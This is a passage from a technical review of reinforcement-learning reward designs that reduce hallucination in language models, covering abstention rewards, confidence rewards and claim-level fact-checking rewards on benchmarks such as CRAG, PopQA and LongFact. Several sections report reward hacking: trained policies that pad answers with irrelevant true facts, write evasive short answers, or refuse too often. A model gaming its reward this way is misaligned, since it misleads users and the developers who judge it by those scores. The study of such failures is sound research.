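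In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared reward designs on CRAG, a set of factual questions, each with up to 50 web pages. They used GRPO to train Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, two small open models, and told every model to answer "I don't know" if uncertain. A larger model judged the test answers against reference answers.

One design used a two-valued reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. This creates the same incentive to guess as an outcome reward of 1 and 0. The other used a three-valued reward, which differed only in giving 0 for an abstention. The table shows the results for Llama on CRAG as percentages of all questions. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

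| Reward in training | Web pages available | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | No | 40.1 | 44.5 | 15.4 |
| Two-valued | No | 42.8 | 57.2 | 0.0 |
| Three-valued | No | 38.7 | 16.3 | 45.0 |
| No training | Yes | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| Two-valued | Yes | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| Three-valued | Yes | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |

When Llama had to answer from memory, the two-valued reward eliminated abstentions. Right answers rose by 2.7 points and wrong answers by 12.7. Qwen's wrong answers also rose, from 48.1% to 64.5%. When the models had web pages to consult, wrong answers fell by 4 points for Llama but rose by 7 for Qwen. So a reward for correctness alone can reduce errors when the model has sources to consult, but it doesn't always. Wei and colleagues say this kind of reward discourages abstention, citing an earlier paper, *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*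 (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025).

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, claim more broadly that reinforcement learning for reasoning makes models hallucinate more. They compared released models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, or trained to imitate such models, with models trained in neither way. DeepSeek-V3 gave truthful answers to 53.0% of TruthfulQA questions, compared with 45.2% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. On HalluQA, a Chinese test, V3 scored 59.1% and R1 scored 51.1%.

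This comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward, because released models differ in many ways. The same paper's results table also includes a counterexample, OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which scored higher than GPT-4o on all three hallucination tests, including 62.4% against 59.0% on TruthfulQA.

Some of the largest falls occurred in small models that had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. One with 7 billion parameters scored 6.9% on TruthfulQA, compared with 36.7% for an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. Because it was trained by imitation, an outcome reward can't have directly caused its low score. The result fits the older prediction that a model becomes overconfident when it imitates answers based on knowledge it lacks.

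In the third test, HaluEval, the model must choose the correct one of two candidate answers. Random guessing should score about 50%, yet the same imitating model scored 11.6%. Ignorance alone doesn't produce a score that low. Many of its outputs may have been unfinished or in the wrong format, which would be a failure but not a hallucination. When Li and Ng read 200 of DeepSeek-R1's mistakes, they found incomplete outputs among them, although incorrect reasoning steps were the most common cause.

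They propose three mathematical reasons why an outcome reward might cause hallucinations:

- **Noisy updates.** If a policy answers correctly with probability p, most samples earn nothing and a few produce a large update. The standard deviation of an update, relative to its average, is √((1 − p)/p). This is 1 when p is 50% and about 10 when p is 1%. (The paper says that the variance itself becomes extremely high for small p, but its formula, p(1 − p) times a constant, shrinks. Only the relative variance grows.)
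- **Randomness.** To find a rewarded answer, the policy has to keep trying different ones, and many of these will be false.
- **Dead ends.** A policy that always gives the same wrong answer earns zero every time. No sample does better than another, so the algorithm has no reason to change anything.

These arguments help explain why a policy fails to learn right answers. They don't explain why it would replace "I don't know" with a wrong answer, because none of the three proofs includes abstention. A policy that always abstained would also fail to learn right answers. The incentive to guess is a better explanation for the loss of abstentions in the experiments by Wei and colleagues.

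Those experiments also test factual questions more directly. Li and Ng's comparison concerns models trained for reasoning in general, and their own training runs, discussed below, used about 8,000 mathematics problems and only 2,000 factual questions.

### Giving abstention its own reward

The three-valued reward sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%. The policy does not need to calculate its confidence, because GRPO compares sampled answers to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Answers with a positive result become more probable, and those with a negative result less probable. If a group of eight contains one right answer, three abstentions and four wrong answers, the right answer and the abstentions score above the average, so they become more probable.

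| Answer | Number | Two-valued reward | Result | Three-valued reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1 | +2.65 | 1 | +1.98 |
| "I don't know" | 3 | −1 | −0.38 | 0 | +0.54 |
| Wrong | 4 | −1 | −0.38 | −1 | −0.90 |

Both rewards favour the right answer most. The two-valued reward discourages abstentions and errors equally, while the three-valued reward makes abstentions more likely. If the group instead had four right answers, three abstentions and one error, the three-valued result for an abstention would be −0.54, and the policy would learn to answer. The three-valued reward favours abstaining whenever the group contains more wrong answers than right ones. The balance of right and wrong answers therefore gives a rough estimate of how likely the policy is to know the answer.

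Wei and colleagues say that abstention is penalised in any group with at least one right answer, which the example above contradicts. Their measurements do show that abstention fell during training across such groups as a whole.

In the tests without web pages, the three-valued reward cut Llama's wrong answers from 44.5% to 16.3%, while right answers fell by only 1.4 points. Qwen's wrong answers fell further, from 48.1% to 8.7%, but so did its right answers, from 30.6% to 24.9%, and it abstained on two-thirds of the questions.

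Wei and colleagues rank methods by the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is what the three-valued reward increases. This favours their own method, but it also does better under most other weightings of right and wrong answers. Compared with the two-valued policy, the three-valued Llama lost 4.1 right answers per 100 questions and avoided 40.9 wrong ones. A user would prefer the two-valued policy only if they valued avoiding a wrong answer less than about a tenth as much as gaining a right one.

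The three-valued policy abstained far more often on hard questions than on ones that are easy to guess. On a set of hard CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, it abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong 15.5% of the time, while the two-valued policy was wrong on nearly all of them. A model can easily guess when a question names the possible answers, such as which of two things is larger. On these questions, the three-valued policy abstained only slightly more than the untrained model (14.6% against 10.7%), and its right answers rose from 49.5% to 68.9%.

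The results held for models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and three different AI judges gave similar error rates for the trained Llama. These judges had reference answers, so they were much better able to grade answers than a judge that relies on its own knowledge.

Training on stored comparisons worked less well. Wei and colleagues used DPO on pairs in which "I don't know" ranked above a wrong answer for questions the model could not answer. With web pages available, 43.7% of answers were wrong, almost the same as before training. Repeating the training with new pairs from the updated model lowered this to 29.5% by the third round, but it rose to 33.9% in the fourth. Fresh samples probably help because the set of questions the model can answer changes as it learns.

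This may also be why it didn't help to label questions in advance. Wei and colleagues marked the questions that the starting model never got right in 256 attempts, and gave abstention on them the full reward of 1. With web pages, this variant led to slightly more wrong answers than the plain three-valued reward (21.9% against 19.4%).

*Rejection Improves Reliability* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduced an earlier method with the same aim, called reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback. When Wei and colleagues ran it on Llama without web pages, it gave 32.2% right answers, 32.8% wrong ones and 35.0% abstentions. It lost more right answers than the three-valued reward and avoided fewer errors. Wei and colleagues were comparing it with their own method, however, and may have tuned it less carefully.

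### When models abstain too much

A higher reward for abstaining raises the confidence threshold for answering, so the model withholds some answers that would have been right. Wei and colleagues tested this by changing only the reward for abstention. The table shows their results for Llama on CRAG with web pages, along with thresholds calculated from the formula in the theory section.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
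|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They call the abstention in the last row excessive. The policy there gave 6.1 fewer right answers per 100 questions than the one in the row above, and 3.6 fewer wrong ones. So about 63% of the answers it gave up would have been right, as we would expect if it had stopped giving answers in which its confidence was between 50% and 75%.

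Whether this is excessive depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If each wrong answer loses three points, the policy in the last row scores 3.1 per 100 questions and the one above it scores −1.6. The first row fits the theory less well. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 wrong answers and 1.1 right ones, so only 13% of the lost answers were right, although the formula predicts between 25% and 50%.

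An evaluator that rejects right answers can make a model abstain far too often. When Wei and colleagues replaced the AI judge used in training with a simple rule, the model abstained on about 96% of questions and got essentially none right.

Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose the evaluator accepts a share a of right answers and rejects every wrong one. An answer with probability p of being right then earns 2ap − 1 on average, while abstaining earns 0. If the evaluator accepts fewer than half of the right answers, perhaps because their wording differs from the reference, answering has a negative average reward even when the policy is certain. The resulting policy would almost never state a falsehood because it would almost always abstain, and a developer who looked only at the hallucination rate would judge the training successful.

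Imitation can teach a model to abstain on unfamiliar trivia, as Kang and colleagues found, but it can also make the model abstain on problems in other subjects that it could solve. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama to say "I don't know" to the CRAG questions it could not answer, then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It abstained on 91.3% of the problems, and the share it answered correctly fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. The model trained with the three-valued reward abstained on only 2.7% and answered 84.6% correctly.

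### Rewarding stated confidence

A model can answer every question and state its confidence instead of abstaining. Wei and colleagues list three reward formulas for this. The first is the Brier-based reward by Damani and colleagues, which is derived in the theory section. The others come from *SaySelf* (2024) and *Rewarding Doubt* (2026). In the table, I is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. The last three columns are calculated from the formulas, using natural logarithms.

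| Reward | Formula | Answer with a 50% chance, honestly labelled | Deliberate error at 0% confidence | Certain right answer at 100% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | I − (c − I)² | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| *SaySelf* | 1 − 2(I − c)² | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| *Rewarding Doubt* | I·log c + (1 − I)·log(1 − c) | −0.69 | 0 | 0 |

For a given answer, all three rewards encourage the model to state the true probability that it is correct. Only the first prevents the exploit described in the theory section. Under the other two, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns as much as a correct answer with 100% confidence. A developer who uses either of them therefore has to keep the reward from changing the answers, or add a separate reward for correctness, as Damani and colleagues do.

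Even a perfectly calibrated model still hallucinates if it always answers, as Wei and colleagues point out, but a label such as "5% sure" beside a date warns the reader. A program can also turn stated confidence into abstention by hiding every answer below a chosen threshold. That threshold can be 50% for a quiz and 95% for a medical question without further training, whereas the three-valued reward required a separate training run for each threshold in the table above.

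The program helps only if the stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (discrimination), which calibration alone does not guarantee. Studies of these rewards therefore need to report both discrimination and calibration error, on unfamiliar questions as well as the kind used in training.

### What a check on the final answer misses

A right answer can come from bad reasoning. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a model was asked how many times the singer Lizzo had won the Grammy for Album of the Year. The model found no mention of a win in its documents and concluded that the answer was zero. This was correct, and the judge marked it as correct. But the same reasoning would give a wrong answer whenever the documents left out a win, and the reward makes such reasoning more likely.

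A response can also contain a fabrication alongside a correct answer. *Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a trained Llama 3.1 8B correctly said that the Philadelphia Flyers last won ice hockey's Stanley Cup in 1975. In its reasoning, the model added that the governor of Pennsylvania at the time was Philipp Mehldau, a name it had invented. The governor was Milton Shapp. A reward based only on the final answer gives this response the same score as one without the invention, and ordinary GRPO reinforces every sentence in it equally.

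Li and Ng tried to correct this by scoring each sentence of the reasoning. Their method, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization, compares each sentence with Wikipedia passages supplied for the question. A sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it, and 0 otherwise. The total reward is the average sentence score plus a score of 1 or 0 for the final answer.

GRPO then computes the usual update for the whole response, but Li and Ng reverse its direction for some sentences. If a response scores above the group's average, the update makes its contradicted sentences less probable and the rest more probable. If a response scores below average, the update still makes its supported sentences more probable.

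The method has two weaknesses in discouraging fabrication. An invented detail that the passages don't mention scores 0, the same as a filler word such as "Wait", so adding it carries no direct penalty. The reward also doesn't score abstention separately, so "I don't know" with no checkable reasoning earns 0, while a wrong answer surrounded by supported sentences can earn up to 1.

Li and Ng trained three small models. For Qwen2.5 7B, truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%, accuracy on HaluEval from 48.0% to 83.0%, and accuracy on GSM8K from 65.2% to 89.5%. They do not report abstentions separately. The starting model was close to chance on HaluEval, so some of the gain there may come from learning to follow the format. The sentence scores seem to have contributed too, because ordinary GRPO on the same questions did worse throughout training.

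Fan and colleagues, who were also testing a rival method, found smaller gains. They ran the method on four models with different training questions, and average accuracy over five factual tests rose by 0.7 to 3.7 points. On TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 46.3% to 47.6%, while Li and Ng had reported an increase from 26.4% to 41.1% for the same model. The two teams scored the answers differently, which explains some of the gap in the starting figures.

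*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) combines a check on the model's reasoning with a reward for abstention. GPT-4o mini splits the reasoning into claims and checks them against a knowledge base, and the share of supported claims gives a reward between 0 and 1. A correct final answer adds 2, a refusal adds 1 and a wrong answer subtracts 1. Following the required format adds 1, and breaking it subtracts 1.

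They trained two reasoning models with 7 billion parameters. The table shows the results for a DeepSeek model on 300 questions from SimpleQA, almost none of which it could answer correctly. The share of right answers is calculated from the other two.

| Reward in training | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.7% | 78.0% | 20.3% |
| Format only | 2.0% | 74.0% | 24.0% |
| Format and supported reasoning | 2.0% | 80.7% | 17.3% |
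| Format and final answer | 2.0% | 60.7% | 37.3% |
| All three | 1.7% | 57.7% | 40.7% |
| All three, but a refusal subtracts 1 | 1.0% | 78.7% | 20.3% |

Ren and colleagues present the drop from 78.0% to 57.7% as a benefit of supervising the reasoning, but their own comparisons suggest that most of it came from the reward for refusing. Without a reward for the final answer, checking the reasoning did not reduce errors. When a refusal scored the same as an error, the improvement disappeared. Adding the reasoning check to the other rewards lowered wrong answers by three points, or nine questions out of 300, which could easily be chance. On a Chinese version of the test, adding the check raised wrong answers from 41.0% to 58.3%.

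The way the reward is calculated may explain that increase. Without the reasoning check, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only when the model's confidence is above 67%. With the check, an attempted answer also gets a reward for supported claims, while a refusal may contain no claims to check and so get nothing extra. If 80% of the claims behind an attempted answer are supported, the attempt gets an extra 0.8, and the threshold falls to 40%. A check intended to reduce fabrication can therefore encourage guessing, as long as enough of the claims in the reasoning are supported.

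The trained model still attempted too many questions. It answered five of the 300 correctly both before and after training, so refusing everything would have removed every error and lost five right answers. Longer training with the same reward can lead a model to refuse most questions. When Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B this way for 200 steps, the model refused 66% of questions across five tests. Its average accuracy was 28.6% before training, 20.8% after 100 steps and 19.1% after 200. They counted refusals as failures and did not report wrong answers separately, so the figures do not show whether the model became more or less reliable when it answered.

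Checking every sentence with a language model is slow, so Fan and colleagues used a check based on word counts instead. A small model extracts a subject and an object from each sentence, such as "Philadelphia Flyers" and "Stanley Cup", and a program counts how often their words appear near each other in Wikipedia. A sentence scores −0.2 if the count is zero, 0.1 if it is at least 20, and something in between for other counts. Training took less than a fifth as long as with Li and Ng's method.

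The count is a rough guide to truth. Fan and colleagues checked 700 sentences and found that 24% of those with a count of zero were correct, and 19% of those with a count of 20 or more were incorrect. True statements about obscure subjects will often lose reward, as they do when a fact-checker's source doesn't cover them.

Even so, the count improved the final answers. Llama 3.2 3B answered 57.8% of TriviaQA questions correctly before training, 59.6% after training without the count and 66.2% with it. Accuracy rose in all 30 combinations of six models and five tests. However, the reward for the final answer is 2 for a right answer and −1 for either an error or a refusal, so it encourages guessing. The accuracy figures don't separate errors from refusals, so although Qwen3 8B improved from 3.0% to 4.9% on SimpleQA, we don't know how many of its other answers were false.

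The example of the governor of Pennsylvania shows how little a sentence penalty may do. When training this model, Fan and colleagues doubled the reward for the final answer, so a right answer in the correct format scored 5. The sentence with the invented name had a count of zero, which would reduce its score in training to 4.8, while the true sentences about the Flyers would score 5.1. If half the responses in a group were right, the group's average would be about 2. All of these sentences would score far above that, so training would make the invented one more likely too. Li and Ng's reversal of the update would avoid this, but only if the supplied passages contradicted the name.

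Another sentence in the same response gave the wrong date and game number for the Flyers' victory, but it would still earn the full bonus because the program checked only the extracted subject and object, "the team" and "Buffalo Sabres".

Fan and colleagues also checked the claims in the model's reasoning against Wikipedia. On 1,000 questions, the share of supported claims rose from 83.7% to 85.0% after training. The trained model made more supported claims (1,443, up from 1,292) but about as many unsupported ones (255, up from 251).

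## Training experiments on long answers with fact-checking rewards

For long answers, developers can turn a fact-checker's labels on individual claims into a reward. The model being trained can raise this reward by leaving out doubtful claims, but also by saying very little or writing about an easier subject. The formula that combines the labels partly determines which of these it learns to do.

### First experiments with stored pairs

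The earliest work used fact-checkers to build pairs of answers for training. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) and *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compared answers for accuracy and used DPO to make the more accurate ones more probable. Tian and colleagues took their training questions from the subject area they were studying, while Lin and colleagues selected factual questions from existing collections of user requests. Another method, RLFH, scores individual statements rather than whole answers.

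Two later teams tried the same method as a baseline, with different results. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each question from Llama 3.1 8B and kept the pair with the largest gap in accuracy among those of similar length. Accurate answers tend to be shorter, so without the length condition DPO could simply teach the model to write less. After initial imitation training followed by DPO, the share of claims supported by evidence rose from 45.0% to 67.8% across six test sets. But GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's only 37.8% of the time.

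Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained Qwen3 8B with DPO, but the share of unsupported claims fell only from 61.9% to 53.4%. They attribute the small drop to the stored answer pairs, because even the preferred answers contain errors and the pairs stay the same while the model changes. Both teams got better overall results from GRPO, which scores new answers from the model throughout training.

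### How the formula changes the best answer

Suppose a model could make ten claims in reply to a question. Eight are each 98% likely to be true, the other two are each 60% likely, and all ten are independent. The table gives the average reward for three possible answers under four formulas.

| Reward | One safe claim | Eight safe claims | All ten claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if every claim is true, otherwise 0 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
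| Share of claims that are true | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Number of true claims | 0.98 | 7.84 | 9.04 |
| True claims minus three times false claims | 0.92 | 7.36 | 6.16 |

A reward that counts true claims favours the longest answer, because it doesn't penalise false claims. This creates the same incentive to guess as an outcome reward does on short questions. A reward for the share of claims that are true favours leaving out doubtful claims, but it gives the policy no reason to prefer eight safe claims to one.

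All-or-nothing scoring also rewards leaving out the doubtful claims, which would cut the chance of a wholly true answer from 0.85 to 0.31. But it rewards leaving out safe claims too, because each one carries some risk of being false. One safe claim therefore scores higher than eight, and an answer with no claims would score 1.

Only the last formula picks the eight safe claims. It applies the threshold formula for short answers to each claim, so a claim is worth including when it is more than 75% likely to be true. None of the reinforcement learning experiments below uses this formula. They use a drift penalty, a relevance judge or a checklist to keep the policy from saying too little.

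### Rewarding the share of supported claims

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues started from the observation that two leading reasoning models did worse on long answers than comparable models without reasoning. Evidence supported 44.7% of DeepSeek-R1's claims, for example, and 55.0% of DeepSeek-V3's. They suspected that developers had trained the reasoning models mainly on mathematics and code and neglected facts, so they trained Llama 3.1 8B with a reward for accurate long answers:

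R = F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·W

- F is the number of claims that VeriScore labels as supported, and T is the total number of claims.
- W is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise.
- λ and μ set the weight of detail and relevance.

An answer in the wrong format scores −1. The team made VeriScore fast enough for training by running its steps in parallel, which cut the time per answer to under five seconds.

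In early runs, the policy learned to score well on both accuracy and detail without answering the question. When asked who Leon Wildes is, it said that he was an immigration attorney, that specific details about his work were not readily available, and that it could offer information on immigration law instead. It then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law, each of which counted as a supported claim.

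The table shows the results of changing the weights. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

| Reward in training | Share of claims supported | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
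| Accuracy and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Adding a small weight for detail to the reward produced the highest accuracy but also the answers GPT-4o preferred least. The researchers found that the policy had padded its answers with general statements that were true but less relevant. A developer who measured only accuracy and the number of supported claims would have chosen this reward.

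According to the paper, rewarding accuracy alone leads to shorter, less detailed answers, yet in this table the number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0 under that reward. The formula may explain the increase. The researchers added 1 to the total number of claims to avoid dividing by zero, which also rewards answers with more claims. If every claim is true, an answer with one claim scores 0.5, one with ten scores 0.91, and one with fifty scores 0.98.

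The paper's best-known result comes from the policy trained for accuracy and relevance. Its hallucination rate, the share of claims that were unsupported, fell by 23.1 percentage points, from 55.0% to 31.9%, and supported claims rose by 23%. The abstract describes a reward with three parts, but this run gave detail a weight of zero. Adding the relevance term lowered accuracy by 1.6 points compared with rewarding accuracy alone, but it reversed GPT-4o's preference.

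### All-or-nothing scoring

Chen, Asai and colleagues used a *binary retrieval-augmented reward*, which scores the answer as a whole instead of counting claims. An AI verifier reads the answer together with passages from web pages, and returns 0 if it finds a contradiction and 1 otherwise. They trained Qwen3 8B on prompts from real conversations and compared this reward with two others. The table shows the average share of unsupported claims on two sets of long answers, the share of wrong answers on two short tests, and the score on AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge compares the model's replies with those of a fixed reference model. Of the short tests, PopQA has questions about people and things of varying fame, and GPQA has graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

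| Reward in training | Unsupported claims | Wrong on PopQA | Wrong on GPQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.9% | 71.2% | 50.0% | 54.7 |
| AI judge's rating of overall quality | 65.4% | 68.8% | 48.0% | 55.0 |
| Share of claims supported | 40.6% | 43.6% | 41.1% | 42.2 |
| All-or-nothing | 37.5% | 26.8% | 28.3% | 53.9 |

Using the judge's rating of overall quality as the reward made fabrication in long answers slightly worse. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale, so accuracy earned little extra reward.

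All-or-nothing scoring reduced unsupported claims by 39.3% relative to the starting rate, or about 24 percentage points. This is close to the 23.1-point fall that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reported, although the models and tests were different. On the short tests, incorrect answers fell by 44.4 percentage points on PopQA and 21.7 on GPQA, which are relative reductions of 62% and 43%. The abstract gives the percentage-point figures as percentages.

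Most of the improvement on short questions came from abstaining. When told to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the trained model abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions. It gave about 2 fewer right answers per 100 on PopQA and 5 fewer on GPQA. When the researchers required an answer to every question, the model was as accurate as before training, so it had not lost the facts it withheld.

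The drift penalty explains this restraint. The reward gives 1 both for a right answer and for "I don't know", so by the threshold formula, the reward alone would make answering worthwhile only at 100% confidence. The penalty preserves the right answers. Suppose the starting model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, answers wrongly 60% of the time, and abstains 10% of the time. Right answers and abstentions get the same reward, so the policy that maximises the objective keeps them in their starting ratio of three to one, while the wrong answers almost disappear. It answers correctly about 75% of the time and abstains about 25% of the time. On new questions, the policy can do this only if it can identify which of its answers are doubtful. It seems to have done so fairly well, because the accuracy of the PopQA answers it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

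Chen, Asai and colleagues found that a policy trained with a drift penalty of 0.001 earned the reward by writing brief, uninformative answers. Raising the penalty to 0.003 prevented this. They also stopped training if any test of general ability fell by more than 10%. Their good results therefore depended on these safeguards as well as on the reward.

On biographies, the trained model made 13.6 claims per answer, down from 30.0. False claims fell by about 16 per answer, while correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

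### Why did all-or-nothing scoring win?

Under all-or-nothing scoring, padding an answer with true sentences doesn't change its reward, which stays at 0 if the answer contains an error and at 1 if it doesn't. Under a graded score, the same padding raises the share of supported claims in an answer that contains an error. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that the policy trained on the graded score drifted towards vague, general statements, which is consistent with its much lower AlpacaEval score.

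They also tested three rewards that share some features with theirs. One converted VeriScore to 1 if at least half of the claims had support and 0 otherwise. Another used the share of claims that the documents did not contradict. The last kept the whole-answer verifier but had it rate answers from 0 to 10. All three made the model's general replies worse, so neither using only two values nor judging the answer as a whole is enough on its own to prevent this.

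Neither test compares a strict score with a graded one while holding everything else equal. The researchers describe their graded baseline without mentioning a relevance term, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had already found that such a reward lowers answer quality unless a judge of relevance is added. The version that converted VeriScore to two values still gave full marks to an answer in which half the claims were unsupported, so padding could push a poor answer past the threshold.

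Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) came closer to that test in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*. They gave an answer a reward of 1 only if a reference text supported every claim in it, and also tried using the share of supported claims as the reward. Rewarding the share led to marginally better accuracy on individual claims, but had little advantage in the number of wholly accurate answers.

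Luo and colleagues also trained four models with each reward, this time including the relevance term in the graded one. On the score that combines precision with the number of supported claims, the two rewards gave results within 0.7 points of each other for every model. Both raised the score by about 6.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B, but for the three Qwen3 models the change ranged from -0.9 to +1.7. Luo and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may have tuned these runs less carefully. Still, all-or-nothing scoring no longer has a clear advantage once a graded reward has some protection against padding.

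### Which claims disappear

The two studies by Chen's teams suggest that a model can learn to drop false claims while losing few or no true ones. Wang and colleagues (2025) found that true claims were lost too. They trained two small reasoning models with their strict reward, subtracting up to 0.2 points for thin answers and 0.2 for formatting errors. The table shows their main results for Qwen3 4B. FACTS Grounding asks for answers based on a supplied document, FActScore asks for biographies from memory, and LongFact asks for detailed answers on many subjects. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

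| Test | Claims per answer | Share supported | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding | 8.5 → 4.2 | 83.6% → 93.1% | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
| FActScore | 16.6 → 8.0 | 28.7% → 75.7% | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| LongFact | 22.6 → 14.7 | 89.9% → 97.3% | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |

On biographies, where most of the starting model's claims were false, training removed about ten unsupported claims per answer and increased the number of supported ones. On the other two tests, where the model was already mostly right, training removed about three supported claims for every unsupported one. We would expect this loss from the ten-claim example, because all-or-nothing scoring rewards deleting safe claims as well as doubtful ones.

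This also makes the disagreement with Chen, Asai and colleagues smaller than it looks, because they counted correct claims on biographies, and the other tests might have shown a loss there too. The results may also differ because Wang and colleagues (2025) trained without a drift penalty, which left their policies freer to shorten answers.

Some of the lost claims may have been repetitive or unimportant, so counting them may overstate the loss to the reader. But the researchers regarded the short answers as reward hacking and tried two remedies. They first rewarded the policy when an AI judge rated its answer more informative than the starting model's, regardless of accuracy. This barely increased the number of claims, perhaps because the judge still rated the shorter, more accurate answers higher. They then rewarded the policy for making as many claims as the starting model. The answers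 grew longer, but this version had the lowest accuracy on all three tests.

Having the judge check every claim in the model's reasoning did not solve the problem either. It improved results on FACTS Grounding but worsened them on LongFact. The researchers suspect that the judge treated tentative steps, which the model later corrected, as false claims.

### Refusing or shortening

Refusals can make a strict reward look more successful than it is. Wang and colleagues (2025) counted a long answer as accurate if every claim in it was right, and they also counted refusals that made no claims. Training raised Qwen3 4B's accuracy on biographies from 5.0% to 44.2%, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that their trained Qwen3 models refused about 30% of these questions. If none of those refusals contained a claim, they account for about 30 of the 44 points. The other model, MiMo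 7B, refused about 20%, yet its accuracy rose only from 1.0% to 10.0%. Either some of its refusals contained claims that the judge marked as unsupported, or the two figures come from different versions of the model.

When the model has stored almost nothing about a person, refusing to write a biography is better than inventing one. But if it has stored five reliable facts, a short biography would be more useful than a refusal, and all-or-nothing scoring gives the model no incentive to write one.

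A model trained to refuse may also do so only when instructed to. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues (2025) included an instruction to answer "I don't know" to unanswerable questions in only half of the training prompts. When tested without the instruction, the model identified none of the unanswerable questions. The researchers recommend that developers put the instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that a deployed model receives before the user's message. Chen, Asai and colleagues also measured abstention with an explicit instruction, so their figures may overstate how often the model would abstain when a user asks a question without one.

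Luo and colleagues reject refusal for long answers and try to remove individual claims instead. Their method, calibration-aware generation, uses imitation rather than a reward:

1. The model answers a question and writes out its reasoning.
2. VeriScore checks the claims in each step of the reasoning and labels the step as reliable or unreliable.
3. GPT-5 rewrites the answer to remove or soften whatever depends on unreliable steps, without adding anything new.
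4. The model learns to write the reasoning, the labels and the shortened answer.

Smaller models go through a further stage in which the teacher is a larger model trained in the same way. After training, the model works without a fact-checker because it has learned to produce the labels itself.

Their mathematical argument for the labels gives the same kind of threshold as the last formula in the ten-claim table, but in practice they chose the cut-off for "reliable" by trying several values.

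The method raised the combined score for Qwen3 8B from 65.6 to 70.6 and for Llama 3.1 8B from 61.5 to 71.8, more than either reinforcement learning reward did in the same tests. Answers from the Qwen3 models became 56–63% shorter. The combined score depends partly on the number of supported claims, so any loss of these claims must have been too small to cancel the gain in precision. Luo and colleagues present the shorter answers as a benefit because they take up to 37% less time to generate.

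To check whether the labels affect the answers, the researchers switched some labels at random. When they marked unreliable steps as reliable, the answers grew longer, and when they marked reliable steps as unreliable, the answers grew shorter. The model's own labels therefore affected how much it wrote.

### Paying for what an answer should contain

By August 2026, the team behind the strict reward had come to see short answers as the main problem. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, object that counting claims gives a trivial fact the same weight as a central one. They had two AI models write a checklist of required and optional points for a good answer to each question. An answer earns 0.8 for covering all the required points, or a proportional share for covering some of them. Optional points can add at most 0.2, and only if the answer covers every required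 point.

The study compared five rewards. In the formulas below, G is 1 if the judge finds no unsupported or contradicted sentence and 0 otherwise, C is the checklist score, and W is 1 if another judge prefers the answer to the starting model's. The results are for Qwen3 4B on two of the study's tests, averaged over two AI judges.

| Reward | FACTS Grounding: wholly supported answers | FACTS Grounding: checklist covered | LongFact: wholly supported answers | LongFact: checklist covered |
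|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 44% | 60% | 17% | 25% |
| G | 81% | 43% | 33% | 27% |
| G, with supported sentences and W | 71% | 55% | 25% | 30% |
| 0.5G + 0.5C | 61% | 72% | 19% | 32% |
| 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1W | 58% | 75% | 22% | 33% |
| C | 25% | 85% | 10% | 39% |

Rewarding the checklist alone made fabrication much worse, as expected from the arithmetic for counting true claims. The three-part reward with the checklist improved both measures on both tests, even though the resulting answers contained more claims that could have been wrong.

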